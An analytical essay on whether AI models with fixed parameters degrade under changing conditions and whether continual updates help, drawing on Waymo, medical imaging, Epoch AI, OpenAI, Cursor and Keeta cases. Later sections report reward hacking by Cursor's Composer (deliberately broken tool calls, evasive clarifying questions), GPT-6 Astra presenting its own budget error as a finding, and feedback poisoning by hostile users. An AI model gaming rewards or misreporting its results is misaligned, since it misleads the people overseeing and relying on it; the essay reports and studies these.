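On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing or holding back all the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, but they kept running on ordinary streets. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), Waymo said the encounters with the construction zone caused no injuries or collisions.

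A closure changes conditions for a car that used the same lanes the day before, but a model with fixed parameters could in principle handle it, because cones, barriers and signs alter what the car's sensors pick up. The same parameters could keep the car going on the open road and steer it away from the closure. If the learned model was at fault, it may have had too little training on closures like this one. Waymo had extended its service to freeways only the year before, so it would have had less experience there than on city streets.

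It is harder to tell whether performance fell. An outsider would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly each month, and neither the company nor the regulator gave that number in explaining the ban. The three cars in one closure are also closer to one failure than to three independent ones, because cars in one fleet normally run the same software, so these three probably did too and were likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

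The case is weakest on the requirement that the parameters stayed fixed. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the DMV said the November incidents came after similar incidents on 18 May had led to restrictions and corrective actions. KQED also links to a June report by the news site TechCrunch that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones. So Waymo had presumably changed the cars' software at least once between the two sets of incidents, and the problem still came back. If the change included new parameters, they didn't fix the problem. But the parameters may have been the same in May and November if Waymo changed only maps or hand-written rules. The public statements about the ban don't identify which part of the system failed, so they don't settle whether the parameters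 changed.

Other causes are also possible. The cars may not have received notice of the closure, or a rule may have made them follow a stored map over the cones in front of them. Outsiders don't have the sensor recordings, but Waymo's engineers could find the cause by replaying them in a simulator, first with the closure marked on the car's map and the original model, and then with the original map and a retrained model. If the first replay fixed the problem, the car had been missing information, whereas if only the second did, the cause was the model's parameters.

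The car at the traffic break may have had a different problem. Overtaking a slow vehicle is usually fine, but it is wrong when that vehicle is a patrol car deliberately slowing traffic. In Choi and Kwon's safety dilemmas, models similarly kept to a habit that a new fact had made harmful. This explanation is a guess based on one incident.

Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. In September 2026, the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and adds that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185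 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, and that human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered only about 50 million miles. Its human crash rate is close to the 3.8 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo's own figures imply, even though most crashes injure nobody. The two studies must have counted different events or compared different roads, so the 68% and 82% reductions aren't directly comparable.

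Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Covariate shift would produce differences between cities, since a model that learned mostly from one city's streets might do worse on another's. But human crash rates also vary between cities, and Waymo's rate is unreliable in a city where its cars have driven relatively few miles.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible, because a serious weakness in a rare situation may barely change an average over millions of miles. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone and Waymo's cars are 50 times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere. That would raise the overall rate by about half a percent, or less than one crash in the 271 million miles. The crash figures also exclude cases where a car enters a closure without hitting anything.

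The 82% isn't clear evidence for fixed parameters either, because it probably covers many versions of software that Waymo keeps revising. Waymo also limits how much shift its cars face. It enters new places in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The freeway ban similarly removes the conditions in which the cars had failed. Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in all its markets. This was the second such halt of the year in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

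### Medical images from another hospital

Medicine should supply better evidence, because hospitals keep records for years and often learn later what the right diagnosis was. Models that read scans also face obvious shifts as hospitals buy new scanners, change how they take images and serve different patients.

Ideally, researchers would follow one unchanged model through several years of scans and compare it with a conventional model on the same patients. Such studies are far from routine. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, searched five databases for work published since 2020 and found 705 independent studies that had adapted a foundation model to a medical imaging task. Only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed external validation, meaning a test on independent data from outside the original study. Just 10 reported how well the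 model's confidence matched its accuracy or gave other evidence about uncertainty. A model could therefore do well in most of these studies without being tested on patients from another hospital or a later year.

The review is more informative about whether changing the parameters helps. Of the 705 studies, 473 included a controlled comparison, usually of different ways to adapt the same pretrained model. Some methods left the model frozen and trained only a small program that reads its output. Others adjusted a small fraction of the parameters, a larger part or all of them. Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking among these methods. Which one did best depended on the task, the amount and kind of data, the alternative it was compared with and how they were tested.

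That is a surprisingly good result for frozen models, given the review's selection criteria. The review excluded studies that only used a frozen model or only trained a simple classifier on its output. Frozen models therefore appear mainly as baselines in papers about adaptation methods, whose authors had some reason to want the baseline to do worse.

These results only partly address premise 5, which is about updates during use. In the typical study, the developers adapt the model once, before anyone uses it, and then test it. A hospital that did the same would still have a model with fixed parameters when its next scanner arrived. The review also gives no average drop in performance at a new hospital, because the tasks and measures were too different to combine.

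A model can also look much worse at one hospital than at another even when its error rates on sick and healthy patients are the same at both. Suppose a model catches 90% of tumors and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. At a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have a tumor, 1,000 scans produce 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two thirds of alarms are right. At a screening center where 2% have a tumor, 1,000 scans produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% are right. Doctors there would have good reason to complain, but the cause is label shift, in this case a lower share of patients with tumors, and retraining the model on newer images wouldn't change that share. The center could instead raise the confidence level at which the model gives an alarm. To choose that level well, it would need to know how far to trust the model's confidence, and only 10 of the 705 studies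 have published evidence on this.

### A shop run by a model

Businesses run by agents test long tasks more directly, since a shop stays open for weeks and mistakes cost money. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop for its employees. Toner describes some of the model's failures in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. It took payments through Venmo, a payment app, but sometimes invented its account address, so the money couldn't reach it. When employees began asking for tungsten cubes, it decided to sell metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told someone that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

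These failures don't fit the case against fixed parameters very well. The payment address was a private detail that training couldn't have supplied but a line in the context could have, and it hadn't changed since the model was trained. The price of a tungsten cube does change, but the model quoted a price without checking rather than quoting an old one, and a model with newer parameters that also didn't check would have lost money too. A harness that refused any sale until the agent had recorded a supplier's price would prevent that mistake with any model.

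The remark about the blazer is harder to explain. It could be an example of self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes. To check, someone would have to find the odd parts of the conversation before the remark, remove them, and rerun the model.

Toner uses the shop to illustrate what researchers call the jagged frontier of AI, a term that goes back to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. Models do very well at some tasks and fail at others that seem no harder to a person. This jaggedness can easily be mistaken for brittleness. If a model was always poor at setting prices, its performance hasn't dropped when it sets them badly, because it never could do that task well. But a manager who has watched it write good code might ask it to set prices and conclude that it can't cope with a change.

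### Office work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that it would otherwise have given its own staff. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much context as a new employee would. It got one attempt at each task and no help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

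The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. That standard is demanding because a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten items would meet all ten only 35% of the time.

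Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. Both had come out that month, so outdated parameters are unlikely to explain their failures.

Missing context could explain some of the shortfall. A new employee starts with about the same information but can ask colleagues questions, and usually gets comments on a draft before anyone calls it a failure. The models couldn't ask questions and received no comments. Giving each model one round of comments and a second attempt would show how much this matters.

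GPT-6 Astra made the most striking mistake while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. With the empty runs counted as wrong, a model that answered 80% of its completed runs correctly would have appeared to score only 62%. Astra misjudged what its own results meant. It had chosen the budget itself and had the empty runs in front of it, so missing information can't explain the mistake, and nothing in the outside world had changed.

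This is also a clear example of an error growing over a long task. The wrong budget was a small mistake, and Astra could have fixed it by raising the limit and rerunning the experiment. But no error message appeared, and the mistaken result became a conclusion. METR's November results on tasks without clear feedback left open whether such errors accumulate or the models have weaker judgment. Here it seems to have been both, since the early error went uncorrected because of poor judgment.

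One failure does look like a failure to adapt. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. The model produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The model didn't infer from the examples in its context what to leave out. This may be one of the skills that are hard to learn through text, like a mechanic's ability to hear that an engine is failing. Further training on Epoch's charts might help, but Epoch didn't test that.

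Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needs judgment. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. The remaining tasks are harder on average than the original set, so a score based on them understates what the models can do for Epoch as a whole.

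Epoch's tests with a video game suggest that neither length nor novelty is the main obstacle. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which winning takes many decisions that depend on earlier ones. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data included a lot about it, and Epoch also tested them on a sequel that came out in 2026. At the hardest settings, Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, while Epoch estimates that top human players win 85% and about 95%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra's win rate also rose relative to that of top players, from a fifth to more than a third. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, its relative win rate would more likely have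 fallen. However, the game shows players promptly when a decision was bad, unlike a research plan.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data of this kind, because its researchers hand work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish a task without a person stepping in. The figures below, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), group the tasks by how long they would take a person.

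| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures record an improvement rather than brittleness, but they also show that agents do much less well in real use than in controlled tests. In METR's tests, recent models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about a working week, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Part of this gap of more than tenfold comes from different measurements. An agent that would have finished alone counts as a failure if a researcher stepped in to save time, and the two organizations estimate human hours differently. The rest may come from the tasks, since a researcher's request often relies on knowledge the researcher hasn't written down.

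The figures also give a rough check on how errors accumulate. The tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first. If agents had a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 5% for March and 21% for October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the agents did better on longer tasks than they would have with a constant failure rate, perhaps because they can do some kinds of task at almost any length and can't do others at all.

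The results by type of work fit this. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The same company's agents did both kinds of work in the same weeks, so the age of their parameters can't easily account for the difference. Writing code for serving models might just be harder, or it might depend more on private systems that the agents had never seen in training. If it does depend more on private systems, better internal documentation or training on the company's own code might raise the success rate.

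OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which would alter the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose a team gave its agents only tasks with a 25% success rate in March, and by October 39% of its tasks had a 79% success rate instead. The average would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The change can also lower the average, because researchers who have come to trust an agent may give it harder problems. Newer models almost certainly account for some of the actual increase, but the totals don't show how much.

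### Why field evidence is thin

Such changes in delegation can also hide a decline in a model's performance. Suppose a model's knowledge of a library goes out of date and its code for that library starts to fail. Programmers notice and stop asking it for such code. Its overall success rate then recovers, because the tasks it can no longer do have dropped out of the data. To detect the decline, an analyst would have to keep testing the model on the same kinds of task, including those that programmers no longer give it.

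Public incidents have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to share a video of a taxi that tries to get around the police than one of a taxi that waits. Even if no system ever got worse, 1,000 companies that each had a 5% chance per year of an embarrassing failure would have about 50 failures a year between them, and reporters could attribute many of these to a changing world after the fact. The number of companies using AI has also been growing, so the number of failures would rise each year even if the systems stayed the same.

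The records that could correct these biases mostly belong to the companies. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles. Crashes are a favorable case because regulators and insurers take an interest in them. A company whose scheduling agent books the wrong room has no reason to publish the error. Companies that do publish also decide what to count. OpenAI changed its method for the comparison between March and October, which may well have improved the estimates but makes them harder to compare with its earlier ones.

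Finally, few commercial systems stay the same long enough to study. Epoch's October test included Fable 5.1, and by the November test there was a Fable 5.2. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 in service for 14 months, so a hospital planning a two-year study of it would have lost access before the study ended. The harness might also have changed during that time. A hospital can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to anyone, and keeping both the model and the harness unchanged. It can then run them on each month's scans for as long as it likes, alongside whatever newer system the doctors are using.

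## What happens when the parameters are allowed to change

A hospital that keeps a model unchanged can measure how much the model's performance declines. It would also need a second copy that kept learning from the same scans to find out whether updates would have prevented the decline. Premise 5, the claim that letting the parameters change during use would remove much of the problem, depends on such comparisons. Researchers have made few of them with large language models and more with small models that control robots. A few companies now update language models from live use.

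### Four ways to update a model

Most updates repeat one operation. Software measures how bad the model's output is with a loss L, works out how L would change if each parameter changed a little, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size. The methods differ in where the loss comes from, which parameters change and how often, and who receives the result.

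| Method | Learns from | Parameters that move | How often | Who gets the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | New text and tasks that the developer collects | Usually all | Every few months | Every user |
| Continual fine-tuning | Recent examples, often corrected failures | All, or a small added set | Days to months | Usually one company's users |
| Test-time training | The inputs themselves, or what follows each action | Usually a small subset | Every batch or step | One running copy |
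| Reinforcement learning from live use | Users' reactions, or whether a task succeeded | Often all | Hours to weeks | Every user of the product |

Developers already retrain periodically when they release new models, but retraining on a fixed schedule may be a poor choice. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) studies systems that reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. On datasets that covered short or artificial periods, the gain from tuning leveled off after the first step. The one dataset with several years of production history was an exception, because the share of true matches kept changing (a label shift). The paper recommends monitoring that share among borderline cases and retuning when it changes.

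None of these methods can supply information that never reaches the model. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this for robots and cars that have fewer sensors than the model had in training. If a driving model trained on six cameras has to work with one, fine-tuning cannot teach it to see traffic coming from the side. It may still learn to judge distance from a single image, which contains clues to distance. This limit is related to the parameter coverage ceiling.

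### World models that correct themselves

Robots are a favorable case for premise 5 because a robot can get a training signal simply by comparing its predictions with what happened. The usual method gives the robot a world model, which predicts the next observation for each possible action, and a planner, which searches for actions predicted to lead to the goal.

Suppose a robot's world model has a single parameter and predicts that a standard push will move a block by θ = 1 centimeter. The block is lighter than the ones in training and moves 1.5 centimeters. The robot can use this observed distance as the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η = 0.2, one update raises θ to 1.2, and a second identical push raises it to 1.32.

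*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to world models that predict a compressed description of the next image. After each short batch of actions, the system makes one update to a few layers, using the five most recent observations, and then plans again. This added at most 0.03 seconds per plan in the paper's timing tests. The table shows success rates for moving an agent through a simulated maze. Each rate is based on 150 attempts with a planner that uses gradients. Both updated versions also adjusted the last stage of the part of the model that processes images.

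| Condition | Fixed | Last layer of the predictor updated | First layer of the predictor updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Lighter agent | 77.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Stronger damping | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| New mazes | 53.3% | 66.0% | 78.7% |

Updating the parameters helped a lot in new mazes. When the physics changed, the gains were small compared with the variation between rounds of testing, and the fixed model already did well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed model was adapting through its input, which included the last three frames. If so, even this small model was doing some in-context learning.

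In a block-pushing task, updating the model's parameters nearly doubled the success rate on shapes it had never seen. Updates helped less when the researchers changed the color of the block or of the fixed target, probably because the model used color to tell the two apart. Updates also compensated for limited training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one familiar shape succeeded 28.1% of the time with fixed parameters and 60.8% with updates, while a fixed model trained on 16,000 recordings reached 43.5%. So part of the benefit came from completing the model's training rather than from adapting to changes in the world.

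Each of these episodes started from the original parameters, so nothing the model learned lasted. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) keeps the updates from one episode to the next. It tested eight changes in physics across four simulated environments. After 500 episodes, the updated model's prediction error was 83% lower on average than the fixed model's, and its planning performance was 153% better. The part that interprets images and the part that scores outcomes stayed fixed, which protects them from damage but also prevents the method from learning a new goal.

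These experiments compare learning in the parameters with no lasting learning. A fairer comparison for premise 5 would include a fixed model that stores what it learns outside its parameters. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SpikeWorld*. They trained a small world model on simulated robot-arm tasks, then sometimes weakened the arm's motors and sometimes made a command in one direction also move the arm in another. Five configurations received the same recorded stream of observations.

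| Configuration | Reduction in prediction error | Memory that changes | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fixed | 0% | 0 | |
| Fixed model with an external correction | 19.3% | 29 KB | 12 ms |
| Small adapter updated | 15.6% | 135 KB | 23 ms |
| Prediction parameters updated | 21.9% | 1.93 MB | 24 ms |
| The same, also replaying old data | 20.4% | 2.69 MB | 174 ms |

Updating the prediction parameters beat the external correction by only 2.6 percentage points, and the external correction did better on one of the three separately trained base models. However, the external correction had an advantage because it chose from 32 kinds of motor change that the researchers had listed in advance, including the ones in the test.

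When the model itself controlled the arm and the motors were weakened, the fixed version completed 53.3% of tasks, while the external correction and the updated model each completed 66.7%. A conventional method that estimated only the strength of the motors completed 65.3% and earned a higher average reward than either. One part of the external correction accounted for most of the improvement in prediction, but removing it did not change any commands. Reporting only prediction error can therefore overstate how much updates improve what an agent does.

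Updating a language model's notes can help in a similar way. In *LongBusBench* (2026), a language model with fixed parameters managed bus routes through seven days of steadily rising load. Passengers waited 4.6% less when its notes were updated than when they were frozen, and waits were shorter on all eight routes.

A Bosch maintenance study that didn't use a foundation model covered 25 product configurations over five years and reported cost indicators more than 40% below its baselines. Five years is a long period for this research, but a specialized industrial model has far fewer other abilities to lose in an update than a foundation model does.

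### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models from live use. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), each accepted or rejected suggestion is a training signal, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the rewards come from the version being updated.

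Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic. With the updates, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. These improvements are real but small for a method that trains on billions of tokens. They are also close to what the rewards measure, so they don't show whether the code got better in ways that users notice only months later. Jackson and colleagues justify the method by the limits of simulated training, which can copy a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, rather than by the model being outdated.

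*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a language model that learns in use. It describes a customer-service agent at Keeta, a food-delivery service that is part of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model. It first trained the model on records of past conversations, then updated it five times from its failures.

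An update starts with a stronger outside model checking conversations around the clock for failures, which further reviews confirm. The system then works out whether the model or something else, such as a tool or a written procedure, caused each failure. People repair the tools and procedures separately. If the model caused the failure, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and writes a corrected decision. The model then acts as both student and teacher. As the student, it receives the conversation up to that point and produces its own decision. As the teacher, it also receives the diagnosis and the correction. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

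| | After initial training | After five updates | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found by inspection | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| User satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | |
| Accuracy in simulated cases | 93.0% | 94.1% | higher |

The satisfaction figures are the most convincing because GPT-5.4 served customers in the same period, so an easier month would have helped both models. The updated model still did worse than GPT-5.4 on simulated cases, but the two models' combined scores were almost equal, at 96.07 and 96.10. Keeta appears to calculate this score by averaging simulation accuracy and the share of conversations without a failure. The switch also cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%.

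This only partly supports premise 5. The first version of Keeta's model was weaker than GPT-5.4 from the start rather than going out of date, and its early mistakes were mostly in rare situations that the old records hadn't prepared it for. Keeta also revises its rules between updates, and the model then has to follow the new rules from its context. The training prepares it for this by mixing failures from different versions of the rules and judging each by the rules in force at the time. The parameter updates are therefore partly meant to make the model better at using its context while its parameters stay fixed.

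Robots can pool their experience in a similar way. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) updated one control model using data from 16 two-armed robots at work, including times when a person stepped in. The model reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, such as restocking groceries, and improved most on tasks that took three to five minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains on fleets of up to 96 robots without expert demonstrations. A shared update lets one robot learn from another's mistake, but a shared memory can do this too.

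### Forgetting and other side effects

Training only on new data lowers the loss on that data without constraining the loss on earlier tasks. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at an old task as it learns a new one. Suppose the loss on an old task is (θ − 1)² and the loss on a new task is (θ + 1)². A model that has learned the old task has θ = 1. If it then trains only on the new task, θ moves to −1 and the old task's loss rises from 0 to 4.

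One remedy is to keep training on a sample of the old data. Another adds a penalty for moving parameters that matter to earlier tasks:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, and λᵢ is large if the old tasks depend on that parameter. A model with many parameters can often learn the new task by changing the ones with a small λᵢ. A model with a single parameter and λ = 1 settles at θ = 0, where the loss is 1 on both tasks.

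Tencent HY Team's *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) argues that when tasks conflict like this, no single set of parameters can serve them all. In its system, a second network generates a temporary change to the parameters for each input, so requests to blur and to sharpen a photo run with different parameters. In image editing, people preferred its results to those of four leading open-source editors 67% to 78% of the time. But once trained, the second network is fixed too, so the system still gives the same answer to the same input. The method could reduce conflicts between tasks but wouldn't give the model new information about the world. The paper leaves tests of learning over time to later work.

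*Continual Learning in Transition* reviews experiments in which language models got worse at knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as researchers fine-tuned them on a series of tasks. Among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, larger ones forgot more. In other experiments, fine-tuning also damaged instruction following and safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on sales data may have no test that would reveal this damage.

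The same survey also covers more encouraging results. In some cases of apparent forgetting, the model still has the knowledge but no longer responds in the right way, so it recovers quickly. Keeping the lowest layers fixed largely prevents this kind of forgetting. In continued pretraining, raising the learning rate again and mixing in a little of the old text let models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learn new text while performing almost as well on the old.

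The training signal also makes a large difference. Models tend to forget less when they train on their own outputs, because the updates stay closer to what they already do. In Keeta's tests, when Jiang and colleagues trained the model to copy a small set of corrected decisions, it collapsed during training. When they trained it to prefer the corrected decision to the wrong one, it learned to hand customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. With the student-and-teacher method, it passed 94.1%. A developer who had tried only the first two methods might have concluded that a model of this size can't learn from its own failures.

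A network can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on very long series of tasks and found that, with standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks until they did no better than a shallow network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values so that the network always has units that can learn something new. Their networks were much smaller than today's language models, so it isn't clear how soon a commercial model would have the same problem.

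Fine-tuning can make a model more brittle. A new output layer usually starts with random values, so the first updates push the layers beneath it in directions that have little to do with the task. Those updates change how the model represents the fine-tuning examples, and its representations of other inputs no longer match. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* describes how this mismatch harms accuracy under distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layer on ten datasets. On average, full fine-tuning was 2% more accurate on familiar data but 7% less accurate on shifted data. Training the output layer first and then the whole model avoids most of the damage, and in their tests it did better than either method alone on both kinds of data.

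### Wrong feedback and hostile feedback

Many test-time training methods use no outside feedback. Some make the model more confident in its own predictions by reducing their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. Suppose an image model sees a bus in fog and assigns 60% to "truck" and 40% to "bus". An update that lowers the entropy pushes "truck" above 60%, which makes the model more likely to misclassify the next foggy bus too. These errors accumulate in the parameters, so deleting the context doesn't remove them.

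*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* treats this and forgetting as the two main dangers of adapting without labels. The remedies it reviews include updating only a few layers, resetting some parameters to their original values, and learning from a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. The survey covers only covariate shift. These methods can't adapt to concept shift, because an unlabeled picture doesn't show that its right answer has changed.

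Feedback from users is better, but a model can learn to exploit the way a company turns that feedback into rewards. In one example reported by Jackson and colleagues, Cursor discarded sessions in which its model, Composer, called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

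The other example was harder to spot. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If an edit earned 1 when the user kept it and −1 otherwise, and a question earned 0, an edit with probability p of being kept would have an expected reward of 2p − 1. The model would then do better by asking whenever p was below 50%, which could be almost every time on a hard project. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

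Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live use, since real users object when they don't get what they want. That is plausible, but in the second case the company found the problem by monitoring the model's behavior. A trick that users like, such as code that looks finished but fails months later, would be much harder to find through user complaints.

Some users may also want to mislead the model. Suppose people keep 70% of edits in style A and 60% of edits in style B, but a tenth of all feedback comes to be from a group that always rejects A and always keeps B. The recorded rates become 63% for A and 64% for B, so training would favor the worse style for every user. The same group could mislead a shared memory, but false entries are easier to remove there. To undo the change in the parameters, the company would probably have to restore an earlier version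 and lose whatever the model had learned since. Keeta's reviewed failures offer more protection than raw reactions do, but this requires running a stronger model to inspect the conversations.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A product that released a version every five hours would go through about 34 versions a week. No outside body could examine each one at length, so the developer would have to rely on automatic tests, which can miss small losses. If each version were 0.1 percentage points worse than the last at refusing dangerous requests, comparing two consecutive versions would probably not reveal the difference, but after a week the loss would be more than three points. Comparing each new version with a fixed earlier one, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would catch this drift.

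Keeta makes fewer releases and puts each through several checks. A new version has to do at least as well as the current one in a simulation based on the latest rules, where software checks whether a refund actually happened. It then has to compare well with GPT-5.4 with real customers, and a person has to approve it. The test cases come from a different source than the failures in the training data. *G-CAST* (2026), which retrains a shopping agent over four periods of changing demand, likewise keeps its test questions out of training. It also keeps testing the agent on questions from earlier periods, so forgetting would lower the agent's score.

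Retesting every skill takes a lot of work when an agent has many approved skills. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) compares ways to decide which skills to keep after the underlying model changes. A company could keep them all, suspend them all, carry over the old decisions, run a sample of fresh tests, or combine a few fresh tests with records of earlier runs. Carrying over the old decisions requires no new tests but assumes that the new model behaves like the old one, which may not be true.

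Keeping the parameters fixed preserves the validity of only some earlier tests. In SpikeWorld, Yu and colleagues confirmed that the trained model gave identical answers to a fixed set of recognition inputs before and after it adapted, so an earlier test of recognition remained valid. But the external correction adjusted the arm's commands and changed its movements, so an earlier test of whether it might hit someone would no longer apply. Similarly, tests of a language model with a growing memory apply to the model with the memory it had when it was tested.

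### The dispute over continual learning

In 2025, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI had to move from imitating human data to learning from its own experience. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn this way. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis": the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding of it is always approximate and must be constantly updated. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

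The hypothesis is a good argument that some part of a system has to keep changing, but that part could be a context or an external memory instead of the parameters, since either can hold a local correction to a general model. SpikeWorld's fixed model recovered most of the benefit of parameter updates this way. The argument for changing the parameters is stronger for an agent that stays in one job for years, because it would eventually have more experience than it could reread for each decision, and some of that experience would be hard to write down.

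People on the other side of the dispute expect longer contexts, better memory and frequent releases to be enough. The first two leave the parameters unchanged, but a new release changes them, so anyone who relies on releases has accepted a slow version of premise 5. They still reject the need for each copy of a model to update itself while it works. Cursor's five-hour cycle makes frequent releases harder to distinguish from learning on the job. Each version of Composer has fixed parameters during use, but a programmer who returns after lunch may get a version that has learned from the morning's sessions. Most of those sessions are other people's, and nobody gets a model fitted to their own project, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations.

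A decisive experiment would run four versions of the same strong language model on real work for a year: one with fixed parameters and no memory, one with memory alone, one with parameter updates alone, and one with both. If memory alone worked as well as both together, the case for updating parameters during deployment would be weak. SpikeWorld comes close to this design, but with a very small model and a short list of possible changes. Cursor and Keeta have enough traffic to try it with language models, although giving some customers a worse version for a year would cost them money.

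The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among the best-known supporters of the view that models are held back by learning abilities they lack. He revised his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 13 November 2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He points to the speed of progress in fields where software can check the answers, such as mathematics, and to what that implies for AI research. He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, including an assessment that METR made after three months inside Anthropic.

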